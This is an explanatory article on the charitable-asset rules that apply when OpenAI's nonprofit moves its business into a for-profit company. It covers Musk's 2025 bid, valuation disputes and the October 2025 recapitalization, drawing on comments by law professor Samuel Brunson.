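# Samuel D. Brunson on the legal limits to moving OpenAI's charitable assets into a for-profit company

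## Brunson's comments and the law on charitable assets

Samuel D. Brunson is an American law professor who writes about the federal income tax and nonprofit organizations. He joined Loyola University Chicago in 2009 and is now its Georgia Reithal Professor of Law and associate dean for academic affairs. His courses include one on nonprofits. He previously practiced tax law at Willkie Farr & Gallagher in New York and clerked for a judge of the Court of Federal Claims, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Samuel D. Brunson*. He also chaired the nonprofit-law section of the Association of American Law Schools and posted its *Call for Papers* on The Surly Subgroup, a tax blog, in 2022.

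OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and later built its business inside a for-profit company. Brunson's public record on OpenAI consists of comments in two press articles. The New York Times quoted one sentence from him in February 2025, in an article known from the Oman Observer's reprint, *What’s behind Elon Musk’s hostile bid for control of OpenAI*. Brunson said that if Musk's bid was legitimate, it "starts to look like the fair price of the assets." Fortune published a longer interview, *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), on April 27, 2026, as Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial. In it, Brunson explained when a donor can sue a charity and what would count as fraud.

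In the Fortune passage most relevant to charitable assets, the reporter paraphrases Brunson rather than quoting him. The paraphrase is that OpenAI licensed its technology to a for-profit subsidiary, that the nonprofit keeps "all the upside" (the reporter's wording), and that nonprofits may earn profits but may not distribute them to shareholders. Brunson may have qualified these points more than the paraphrase does.

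Brunson has published no article on OpenAI. Loyola's list of his work, which runs into 2025, has no title on the company, and his blog posts cover topics such as the child tax credit and the charity at the center of the 2019 college-admissions scandal. Some of his scholarship addresses a related question, what happens when a tax-exempt organization breaks the rules. A 2011 article proposed an intermediate penalty for charities that campaign in elections. Herzig and Brunson (2017), in *Let Prophets Be (Non) Profits*, start from the Supreme Court case that let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoke a university's exemption over its racist policy. Brunson (2023), in *Go Tell It [to the IRS]*, found that the IRS has generally avoided fights with churches over their business activities. None of this work is about selling a charity's business, so the rules that follow come from the tax code,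 the IRS and other scholars.

### Profit without owners

An organization becomes a nonprofit under state law and tax-exempt under federal law. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities from income tax if they are "organized and operated exclusively" for purposes such as religion, science, education or charity. A charity has directors but no owners, so nobody holds shares in it or has a claim on any money left at the end of the year.

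A charity may still make a great deal of money. Musk has compared OpenAI to a charity that set out to save the Amazon rainforest and became a lumber company. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, replies that large profits alone do not disqualify a charity, since otherwise Harvard could not be tax-exempt. Jones explains in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* that charities buy what they need at market prices and should build up reserves. However, they may not pay the surplus out to private people, a rule the legal scholar Henry Hansmann named the nondistribution constraint.

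The constraint has a large exception. In 1998, after years of pressure from hospitals that needed capital, the IRS accepted that a charity could form a partnership with private investors and share profits with them, as long as the structure kept the charity operating for public benefit. Jones concludes that OpenAI's charity could have passed profit to investors whose money it needed with no limit in practice. The summary in Fortune is right about the charity itself but incomplete about the group, because a for-profit subsidiary can have its own investors, and what it owes them does not go to the nonprofit.

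### Assets that must stay charitable

The ban on distributions would mean little if directors could close the charity and divide up its property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), federal regulations require a charity's founding document to limit the charity to exempt purposes and to dedicate its assets, expressly or by implication, to an exempt purpose on dissolution.

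State law can restrict charitable assets more than federal law does. Nonprofit law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz explain in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) that the assets OpenAI's charity already holds must remain charitable, whether the board dissolves the charity or rewrites its purposes. Whether those assets must also serve the same charitable purpose depends on the state and on any restrictions attached to them. Federal law allows a dissolving charity's assets to go to another charity, or to a government for public purposes. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. An AI research charity that gave everything to a food bank would therefore meet the federal test but could still violate Delaware law.

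This is why a "conversion" of a charity into a company is in substance a sale. A charity has no shares for investors to buy. Instead, it gives up its business, the buyer pays fair market value (the price a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither had to deal), and the charity keeps the payment. The payment, whether cash or stock in the new company, replaces the old assets, and the charity must likewise use it for charitable purposes.

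Selling a charity's assets at full price protects their value, but not necessarily the charity's purpose. Suppose a charity controls a laboratory so that it can stop dangerous research. If it sells that control for its full value, it loses no money, but it does lose its means of stopping the research, and the proceeds may not buy anything comparable. Brunson's sentence in the Times concerns only the price. In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that the law requires OpenAI's nonprofit both to receive fair market value and to keep its purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's) benefits humanity.

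The sources quote different statements of OpenAI's charitable purpose. In the certificate of incorporation quoted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the purpose is to research, develop and distribute AI technology that will benefit the public, with open-sourcing "when applicable." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes articles of incorporation in which the purpose is to ensure that AGI is beneficial. Selling technology is arguably easier to reconcile with a duty to distribute it than with a duty to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

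### Private inurement

Federal law adds two prohibitions that depend on who gains. The first bars private inurement, the passing of a charity's earnings or assets to an insider. Section 501(c)(3) denies tax exemption unless "no part of the net earnings" benefits a private shareholder or individual, which the regulations define as a person with a personal and private interest in the organization's activities.

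The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), which describes the rules but has no legal force itself, lists founders, directors, officers, key employees and contributors as possible insiders, along with anyone who has a close working relationship with the charity. A person's title does not determine whether they are an insider. In *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999), a federal appeals court looked at who actually controlled the charity and held that a contract unfavorable to the charity did not by itself make an outside party an insider.

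"Net earnings" covers almost any use of a charity's assets by an insider, apart from reasonable pay and dealings at arm's length, meaning on the terms strangers would reach. The closest precedent to a bad conversion is the *Anclote* case of 1998. The Tax Court found inurement there because a hospital's board members had bought the hospital for significantly less than fair market value. Insiders may buy from their charity at a fair price, but they cannot defend a deal simply by showing that the charity gained from it, since the IRS asks whether the people in control protected the charity's interests at every stage.

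No amount of inurement is permitted, even if the organization does good works elsewhere. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Private Inurement and Operational Failure* (2025) cites an October 2025 court decision on a family-controlled church in Oregon to show the "absolute nature" of the ban. In practice, the IRS has been slightly more lenient. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1998 memorandum in which the IRS let an organization that ran a fair give free passes to its shareholders because the passes helped promote the event.

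### Private benefit

Private benefit is a wider category that, according to the IRS guide, includes all inurement. It covers a benefit to any private person, insider or not. The restriction on it rests on the requirement that a charity operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes.

Some private benefit is unavoidable, since a charity that pays rent benefits a landlord. The IRS therefore tolerates it when it is incidental in two senses. The charity must be unable to achieve the public good without also benefiting those private people, and the benefit to them must be small next to the benefit to the public. Two old rulings show where the line runs:

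- An organization that preserved a lake as a public recreation area kept its exemption, although the owners of lakefront property gained. Nobody could clean the lake without helping them.
- Residents who formed an organization to beautify their own city block did not qualify. Membership was open only to people who lived, owned property or ran businesses there, and the work mainly enhanced their property rights.

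The IRS also denied tax exemption to a gallery that promoted modern art because 90 percent of each sale went to the artist, which it considered too large a private benefit. In a conversion, the prohibition on private benefit is the one that applies to a buyer with no position inside the charity.

### Penalties, and a worked example

The IRS can revoke a charity's exemption for either violation. Revocation is an awkward remedy for a looted charity, because it penalizes the charity and leaves the insider holding the gain. Until the 1990s the tax code generally offered nothing else for public charities, and in 1993 the head of the IRS asked Congress for something in between. Congress responded in 1996 with section 4958, an excise tax on "excess benefit transactions." These are deals in which a charity gives a person with substantial influence over it more than it gets back. The tax also applies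 to such a person's family and to companies they control, and it works in steps:

1. The person who benefited owes 25 percent of the excess.
2. If that person does not correct the transaction in time, a further tax of 200 percent of the excess falls due.
3. A manager who knowingly took part owes 10 percent of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction.

The IRS can impose these taxes instead of revocation or alongside it. According to its guide, the taxes are generally the only sanction unless the excess is serious enough to cast doubt on whether the organization still functions as a charity.

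In a hypothetical case, a charity that develops water filters owns a patent worth $10 million, and its founder, who still sits on the board, buys it for $4 million. The founder is an insider and has gained $6 million, so the sale is both private inurement and an excess benefit transaction. The founder owes $1.5 million in tax, and another $12 million if the transaction stays uncorrected. A director who knowingly approved the sale owes a 10 percent tax, which would be $600,000 but is capped at $20,000. The charity could also lose its tax exemption.

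Now change the facts:

- The founder pays $10 million, and directors with no stake in the deal approve it beforehand on the strength of a documented appraisal. This breaks none of the rules above. The regulations presume such a price reasonable unless the IRS can show otherwise, and the $10 million remains charitable money.
- A manufacturer with no connection to the charity pays $4 million. Without an insider there is no inurement and no tax under section 4958. The $6 million discount is still a private benefit, and probably too large and too unnecessary to count as incidental. State officials would also want to know why the directors gave it away.
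- The founder pays the full $10 million and the charity spends the money on a concert hall. Nobody has gained improperly. The problem, if there is one, lies in state law, because money that belonged to clean water has gone to music.
- The founder pays the full $10 million, but the charity is a private foundation, the class of charity that draws its money from few sources. Under section 4941 a sale between a foundation and its insiders is self-dealing even at a fair price, and the founder owes 10 percent of the whole amount, or $1 million.

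After the 2025 restructuring, some commentators thought OpenAI's nonprofit had become a private foundation. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why it remains a public charity and so falls under the tax on excess benefits, not the stricter one on self-dealing.

For a public charity, then, the outcome depends almost entirely on valuation. In *Caracci v. Commissioner* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted the taxpayers' valuation of a transaction, under which there was no excess benefit. Even a patent with a known royalty stream is hard to price, and a controlling interest in a fast-growing AI company leaves far more room for disagreement, both honest and dishonest.

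### Who enforces the rules, and when a purpose can change

State attorneys general have the main responsibility for protecting charities' assets. In a letter to California's attorney general, the advocacy group Public Citizen cited a state statute that gives that office "primary responsibility" for this, and others that let it ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. Delaware and California share this responsibility for OpenAI. It incorporated in Delaware, and nonprofit-law scholars wrote in the Omaha Daily Record in November 2024 that its headquarters and most of its assets are in California. A board that wants to dissolve a charity or change its purposes must typically notify the state attorney general first.

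The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption or assess an excise tax, but neither remedy returns a patent or a laboratory to the charity. Courts decide the cases that regulators bring and the challenges that taxpayers bring against the IRS. Donors mostly have no role in enforcement. Brunson told Roytburg that someone who dislikes what a charity does with a gift can, as a general rule, only stop giving.

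Much therefore depends on a few public offices. In March 2024, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that depleted state and federal budgets would make it hard for regulators to intervene effectively against incentives as large as OpenAI's. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation, with extensive negotiations and concessions by the company. The fear that nobody would act was therefore too pessimistic, though the concessions may not have been enough.

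Courts can also redirect charitable assets under the doctrine of cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible." It applies when the original purpose has failed, typically because it has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. For example, since smallpox has been eradicated, a court may redirect a fund for smallpox patients to patients with another infectious disease, but not to the donor's heirs or the trustees. The doctrine does not apply merely because directors have found something more profitable to do or find the original purpose inconvenient when raising capital.

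A nonprofit corporation can also amend its charter, which is easier than showing that its purpose has failed. On the Delaware view, however, the assets it already holds are devoted to its existing purposes, and an amendment alone may not release them. Chan Loui and Horwitz describe the general standard as "extraordinary circumstances" and saw none at OpenAI. The company's best answer is that it could not raise enough money as a charity to pursue its mission at all. This impracticability argument is weaker because OpenAI had already attracted billions of dollars through a subsidiary its nonprofit controlled.

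### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

- December 2015: The founders set up OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, which the IRS recognized as a tax-exempt charity in 2016.
- March 2019: OpenAI announced a for-profit limited partnership (which Roytburg misdates to 2023), in which investors accepted a cap on their returns and the nonprofit's board kept control.
- December 2024: OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it.
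- May 2025: OpenAI gave up that part of the plan and announced, in words quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025), that its business would "continue to be overseen and controlled by" the nonprofit.
- October 2025: After an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake and, as its critics acknowledge in *OpenAI Report Card*, kept control.

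## Musk's 2025 bid and the price of the nonprofit's assets

In early 2025 OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control over its for-profit arm and compensate the nonprofit with shares, but had not announced how many. On February 10 a group led by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran its competitor xAI, offered $97.4 billion for everything the nonprofit owned. The board refused four days later, but the bid had given regulators an outside figure to compare with OpenAI's own.

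### The offer and Brunson's comment

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff (2025), sent the offer to the nonprofit's directors as a letter of intent. The buyers, who included xAI, Baron Capital and several other investment firms, offered about $97.375 billion and expected to pay entirely in cash. The letter did not commit anyone to a purchase. The price was based on a "limited review" of financial information, the parties would still have to negotiate the final terms, and the buyers could withdraw if they were not satisfied after inspecting OpenAI's books. The letter would lapse on May 10 if the parties had not reached an agreement.

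Brunson commented before these terms were public. The Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted dates from Tuesday, February 11, judging by the events it mentions. *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* (Mathews, 2025) reported that OpenAI's lawyers filed the letter in court the next day.

Brunson attaches two conditions to his remark about a fair price. The bid has to be legitimate, and "they" have to think it "reasonably likely that he can come up with the money." ("They" are probably the nonprofit's directors, though regulators would want to know the same thing.) The reporters went further and wrote that Musk had set a "floor price," but Brunson did not call it a floor. A floor would be a minimum, and better information could lower an estimate of a fair price as well as raise it.

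### What the nonprofit had to sell

Investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm, like its employees, held rights to a portion of the profits rather than ordinary shares. These rights were capped at up to 100 times the original stake, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* Under a 100-fold cap, someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything the stake earned beyond that.

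In a November 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rose Chan Loui pointed out that Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, so a 100-fold cap on its returns would let it collect over $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. Musk testified in 2026 that capped returns were compatible with a charity unless the limits were high enough to allow unlimited profits, The Mendocino Voice reported. A trillion-dollar cap is arguably close to allowing unlimited profits.

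A right like this pays only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, and then it pays an enormous amount. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, gave an example. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit's right would be worth roughly nothing. If it had a 1 percent chance of making $100 trillion and otherwise made nothing, the right would be worth about $1 trillion. More exactly, the nonprofit would collect everything above the first trillion, so the expected value is 1 percent of $99 trillion, or $990 billion, before any discount for the wait. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected value is $99 billion, which is close to Musk's offer. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so this method can support nearly any price. Chan Loui did see one piece of evidence that the right was worth something. New investors wanted the caps removed, and they would hardly demand that if they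 never expected to reach them.

The nonprofit also had a claim on OpenAI's intellectual property. Chan Loui had heard estimates of what the nonprofit should receive for that claim ranging from $37 billion to about $80 billion, half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation at the time. Microsoft's rights to the technology would end once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI.

The contracts were private. Chan Loui told Transformer that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of the company's future profits, an inference from a tax filing in which the nonprofit reported no "controlled entities." That would cap its share at $78.5 billion of the $157 billion, not counting any payment for control. Transformer found that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Musk's group was also guessing, and assumed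 in its letter that OpenAI's public statements about what the nonprofit owned and controlled were accurate.

### The value of control

Buyers normally pay extra for a controlling stake. Wiblin put this control premium at 20 to 40 percent, and Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* gave a usual range of 20 to 30 percent, with a maximum of 70. Obsolete applied its percentages to a possible $300 billion valuation of the whole company and concluded that control alone could be worth $60 billion to $210 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the $300 billion belonged to investors and employees, who were not selling.

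Chan Loui assumed the premium applies to the value of the shares being sold. Adding 20 to 40 percent to the $78.5 billion ceiling gives $94 billion to $110 billion, a range that includes Musk's bid. But SoftBank was by then discussing investing at a $260 billion valuation, for which the same calculation gives $156 billion to $182 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, recorded just after the offer, Chan Loui said the bid might be adequate for the older valuation but perhaps not for the newer one.

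Lawyers disagreed on whether OpenAI had to pay the nonprofit separately for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, told Transformer that the law did not require it. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be paid for everything of value it lost, including control and the company's dedication to a charitable purpose.

Even if a control premium is due, ordinary premiums are a poor guide to its size. A commercial buyer pays for control because it expects to run the company more profitably. The nonprofit held control so that it could put safety and public benefit ahead of profit, and investors would pay to remove that power. The market can therefore estimate what investors gain when the nonprofit's control ends, but that is not the same as what the public loses.

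The prospect of AGI makes control of OpenAI even harder to price. Michael Dorff, who directs a business-law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete that if AGI were five years away, control "could be worth almost infinite amounts of money," or everyone might be dead. Encode, an advocacy group, argued in a court brief that control over AGI was "priceless" and that the charity should not sell it at any price. Encode relied on OpenAI's own prediction that AGI could transform society so much that money would lose its value. Taking OpenAI's forecasts seriously makes it harder to name an adequate payment, which is awkward for the company.

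However, control over a laboratory only matters while the laboratory is near the front of the field, and OpenAI maintained that it could not stay there without investors who disliked the nonprofit's control. If that is true, the control the nonprofit was selling would soon have been worth much less. Wiblin doubted that OpenAI had run out of investors willing to accept the old terms.

### Insiders on both sides of the sale

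A buyer and a seller normally price something this uncertain by bargaining at arm's length, but in OpenAI's restructuring the two were not clearly separate. Sam Altman ran the company, sat on the nonprofit's board and, according to Chan Loui, now wanted equity. Employees held profit interests, and they and the investors would get whatever the nonprofit did not receive. The nonprofit had reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022.

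OpenAI was also under pressure to reach a deal, because investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could demand their money back with 9 percent interest if it did not restructure within two years. Fair market value assumes that nobody is forced to deal, and a deadline like this weakens that assumption.

In a statement quoted by Ghaffary in *Elon Musk's bid to control OpenAI complicates for-profit transition*, Toberoff objected to a value set by "insiders negotiating on both sides of the same table." Toberoff was not neutral, since he represented a bidder, but nonprofit lawyers had the same worry. Chan Loui thought only directors without a financial interest should decide, with their own lawyers and ideally their own valuation experts. Altman could present his case but should stay out of the discussion and the vote. When Altman answered the bid on X with "no thank you" before the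 board had responded, Chan Loui called it a slip, because the decision was not his to make.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had already told the court in December 2024 that any restructuring would have to pass the state's "entire fairness" test, which covers both the process and the price of a conflicted deal. An outside offer is useful evidence in such a review because the bidders do not sit on the seller's board.

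### Comparing the bid with the planned stake

Ghaffary reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the nonprofit about 25 percent of the restructured company. The value of that stake, and how the bid compares with it, depends on which valuation one uses:

| Valuation of OpenAI | 25 percent stake | Musk's bid as a share of the valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024 funding round) | $39 billion | 62 percent |
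| $260 billion (SoftBank talks) | $65 billion | 37 percent |
| $300 billion (SoftBank talks, higher figure) | $75 billion | 32 percent |

The two SoftBank figures differ by $40 billion, the reported size of the new investment, so they may be OpenAI's valuations before and after that investment. At the $260 billion valuation, the bid exceeded the value of the nonprofit's planned stake by about $32 billion.

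Press reports at the time often made the gap look larger. The Information had reported a stake worth $37.5 billion in October 2024, Ghaffary's source implied roughly $40 billion, and the Financial Times reported about $30 billion in January 2025. Musk was offering between two and a half and three times these amounts. But the $37.5 billion and $40 billion figures are 25 percent of valuations from 2024. By February, the same percentage was worth far more, even though OpenAI had not offered the nonprofit anything more.

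Even at the same valuation, the two offers differed. Musk's group proposed cash for all of the nonprofit's assets, including control. OpenAI proposed shares, which the nonprofit might be unable to sell for years, though they could rise in value. Musk's group would have bought the nonprofit's existing position, which ranked behind the investors' claims, rather than 37 percent of OpenAI. The SoftBank valuation, by contrast, probably assumed that the caps and the nonprofit's control would be removed.

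### The board's refusal

The board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. Its lawyer, William Savitt, wrote that the proposal was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission," according to CBS News' *OpenAI unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover bid*. The directors were entitled to refuse on that ground because a nonprofit's board has no duty to take the best price, as Nolan (2025) explained in *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*. Chan Loui thought that once OpenAI had shown it was open to a deal, the board had to consider unsolicited bids but did not have to accept one.

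Musk said he wanted to return OpenAI to open-source, safety-focused work. The letter contained no such commitment, and the sale would have left the nonprofit with a lot of cash and no laboratory. This is a good reason to reject Musk's bid, but it is also a reason to reject OpenAI's own plan at the time, which would have taken control away from the nonprofit for less money. The board could answer that a company with OpenAI's stated mission was a better home for the technology than a competitor, but it would have had to argue this to the attorneys general.

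OpenAI also disputed that the bid was real. In counterclaims filed against Musk that April, OpenAI (2025) called it a "sham" and alleged that:

- The letter came with no evidence of financing, and none of the investors had examined the business.
- Ron Baron, one of the backers, admitted on television to having committed only $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
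- The price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in an Iain Banks novel.

These are an opponent's allegations, and the price could be serious even if its last digits were a joke. The bid's weak financing is harder to dismiss, because Musk's wealth was mostly in Tesla stock and xAI's last reported valuation was about $40 billion, less than half the bid. Musk also approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing, according to a court filing reported by CTV News, but Zuckerberg did not join.

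The 2026 trial did little to help the bid's credibility. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's finances, testified that as far as he knew, nobody in the group had internal OpenAI documents, according to AIChief. The judge said she would strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it, Swift (2026) reported. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026), so the verdict did not settle what the assets were worth.

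OpenAI also replied that Musk had contradicted his own argument in the lawsuit that the charity's assets could not be "transferred away" for "private gain," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $97.4 Billion OpenAI Bid in Court Filings* (2025). Musk's lawyers answered that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion, and that otherwise the charity should receive what "an arms-length buyer" would pay, Economy Middle East reported. These positions are logically consistent, since someone can oppose a sale and still want a full price if it happens, but offering to withdraw made Musk look less like a buyer. In the rejection letter, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI's board unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion takeover offer*, Savitt cited the new condition and concluded that the bid was "not a bid at all."

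### Whether the bid set a floor

Chan Loui also used the word "floor," but more modestly. She told Goldman (2025), in *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, that OpenAI could pay less if it explained why the assets were not worth that much or why its own offer was better. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, similarly told Ghaffary that the board could refuse the bid but could not ignore its implications for the valuation.

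This seems right, and it is about as much as the bid can show. A bid sets a true floor on the price only if the buyer is bound to pay, and Musk's group could have inspected the books and then lowered its price or left. Obsolete reported that the group had also promised to match higher bids, but the letter contains no such promise. The buyers were poorly informed, and one of them was a competitor that might pay extra to absorb or slow down OpenAI. Based on evidence that emerged later, it is doubtful that the bid met Brunson's condition about the money, and at best contested that it met his condition about legitimacy.

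The bid still made a very low price harder to defend. If OpenAI had offered the nonprofit $30 billion in exchange for control, the attorneys general could have asked why a group of professional investors had bid three times as much. From May 2025 OpenAI had a better answer, because under its revised plan the nonprofit would keep the control that Musk's group had offered to buy.

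## The for-profit subsidiary and the 2025 recapitalization

Musk alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. Brunson told Fortune in April 2026 that this description does not match how nonprofit law works, although most of the reasoning in the article is in the words of the reporter, Roytburg. As Roytburg paraphrases him, OpenAI's nonprofit still exists, licensed its core technology to a for-profit subsidiary, and keeps all the upside from that subsidiary.

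The article quotes Brunson directly only on his conclusion that, unless OpenAI's founders made Musk "an explicit promise" never to create a for-profit subsidiary, "it's hard to see how he was defrauded." That conclusion concerns fraud against one donor, but the steps in his reasoning that the article paraphrases would also help to defend the subsidiary itself, so each is worth checking.

### Brunson's argument about the subsidiary

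The nonprofit still exists, but that proves little, because OpenAI's December 2024 plan would also have kept it while taking away its control of the business.

OpenAI's account of the technology differs from the one in Fortune. In May 2025 the company answered a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that wanted California to intervene. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that the nonprofit "transferred certain assets" to the subsidiary in 2019. In exchange it received a capped equity stake, on top of its right to the profits left over after everyone else reached their caps. The company says the stake matched the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested. A charity can lawfully license or transfer a patent at a fair price, but the valuation matters much more in a transfer, because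 the charity gives up ownership of the patent and has only what it got in return.

"All the upside" was never quite accurate, because until October 2025 investors and employees had first claim on the profits, up to their caps. By the time Brunson spoke, the caps were gone. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft 27 percent. That leaves about 47 percent for employees and other investors. It is true, however, that whatever the nonprofit's own shares earn must stay charitable. Brunson may have made this narrower claim, and the paraphrase may have left out the qualification.

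### Equity for founders, employees and Microsoft

The ban on private inurement applies to OpenAI's equity only when an insider holds it. Altman is surely an insider, as chief executive and a director, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, probably is too. Most engineers are not, so the looser limit on private benefit applies to them. OpenAI has a decent argument that their benefit is incidental, since it could not hire people away from for-profit laboratories without competitive pay. Even very large pay can be reasonable if a rival would offer the same for the same work.

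In 2017 Brockman wrote in private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The note looks bad, but inurement depends on what an insider received and gave in return, not on what the insider hoped for.

The recapitalization raises a harder question than the original grants of equity did. When OpenAI removed the profit caps, everyone whose returns had been capped stood to gain, and the nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps. If the nonprofit's new shares were worth less than that claim, private holders received the difference, which would be inurement if they were insiders and private benefit otherwise.

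The attorneys general of Delaware and California both reviewed the exchange. Delaware's hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent adviser and made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of the aims of the review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California was more guarded, and did not publicly find that the price was right. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object in reliance on OpenAI's information, including the representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. California reserved all its rights, and its promise depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

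OpenAI describes Microsoft as an outsider that has no seat on the nonprofit's board, gave up a nonvoting observer's seat in July 2024, and negotiated every arrangement at arm's length. If so, the relevant limit is private benefit. Microsoft received substantial benefits in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and its rights to consumer hardware. It had also invested billions of dollars in the business, and a charity may share profits with investors as long as it keeps operating for the public. The case for Microsoft's stake therefore depends partly on whether the nonprofit actually controls the business.

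Critics have since raised a more conventional inurement problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, lists transactions with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold personal stakes:

- About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held equity in it.
- OpenAI has discussed buying power from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion.
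- Sierra, whose chief executive Bret Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board, is an official OpenAI partner.

The critics call these deals self-dealing, but a public charity may lawfully deal with an insider's company at a fair price. The deals are also the for-profit company's, and the charity owns about a quarter of that company. The list identifies deals that could involve inurement but does not establish that any of them do.

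### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 deal

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would have run OpenAI's entire business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder, with its own staff and a grant program in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it proposed this because investors wanted conventional equity. Chan Loui notes that investors in a $40 billion funding round in April 2025 could also withhold or reclaim up to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

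On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company credited consultation with civic leaders and the attorneys general, while Delaware said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two states. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off Musk's bid. The Financial Times had reported in February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against it. Such rights protect a charity's directors from a takeover as well as protecting its mission.

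The deal closed on October 28. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics who had opposed the restructuring, compares the result with the two earlier arrangements:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and can remove the company's directors; approves safety and security decisions |
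| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, by a 2023 press report, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

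The group counts 20 concessions in the agreements with California and Delaware. The nonprofit controls the company through Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. The company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

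This control is limited because the nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares. The board must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but it does not need the state's permission. An attorney general who disagreed would therefore probably have to sue.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes against removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares, including Microsoft, would have to agree. The required percentage will fall if new share issues dilute the nonprofit.

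On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that this form of company suits a business that adds a public purpose, whereas OpenAI was a charity adding a profit motive. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt concludes that the new structure creates "real friction but fires on the wrong triggers."

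### Comparing the stake with Musk's bid

The nonprofit's $130 billion stake was worth about a third more than Musk's $97.4 billion bid. If the bid was close to a fair price, as Brunson's conditional remark suggested, the nonprofit received more than a fair price and kept considerable control.

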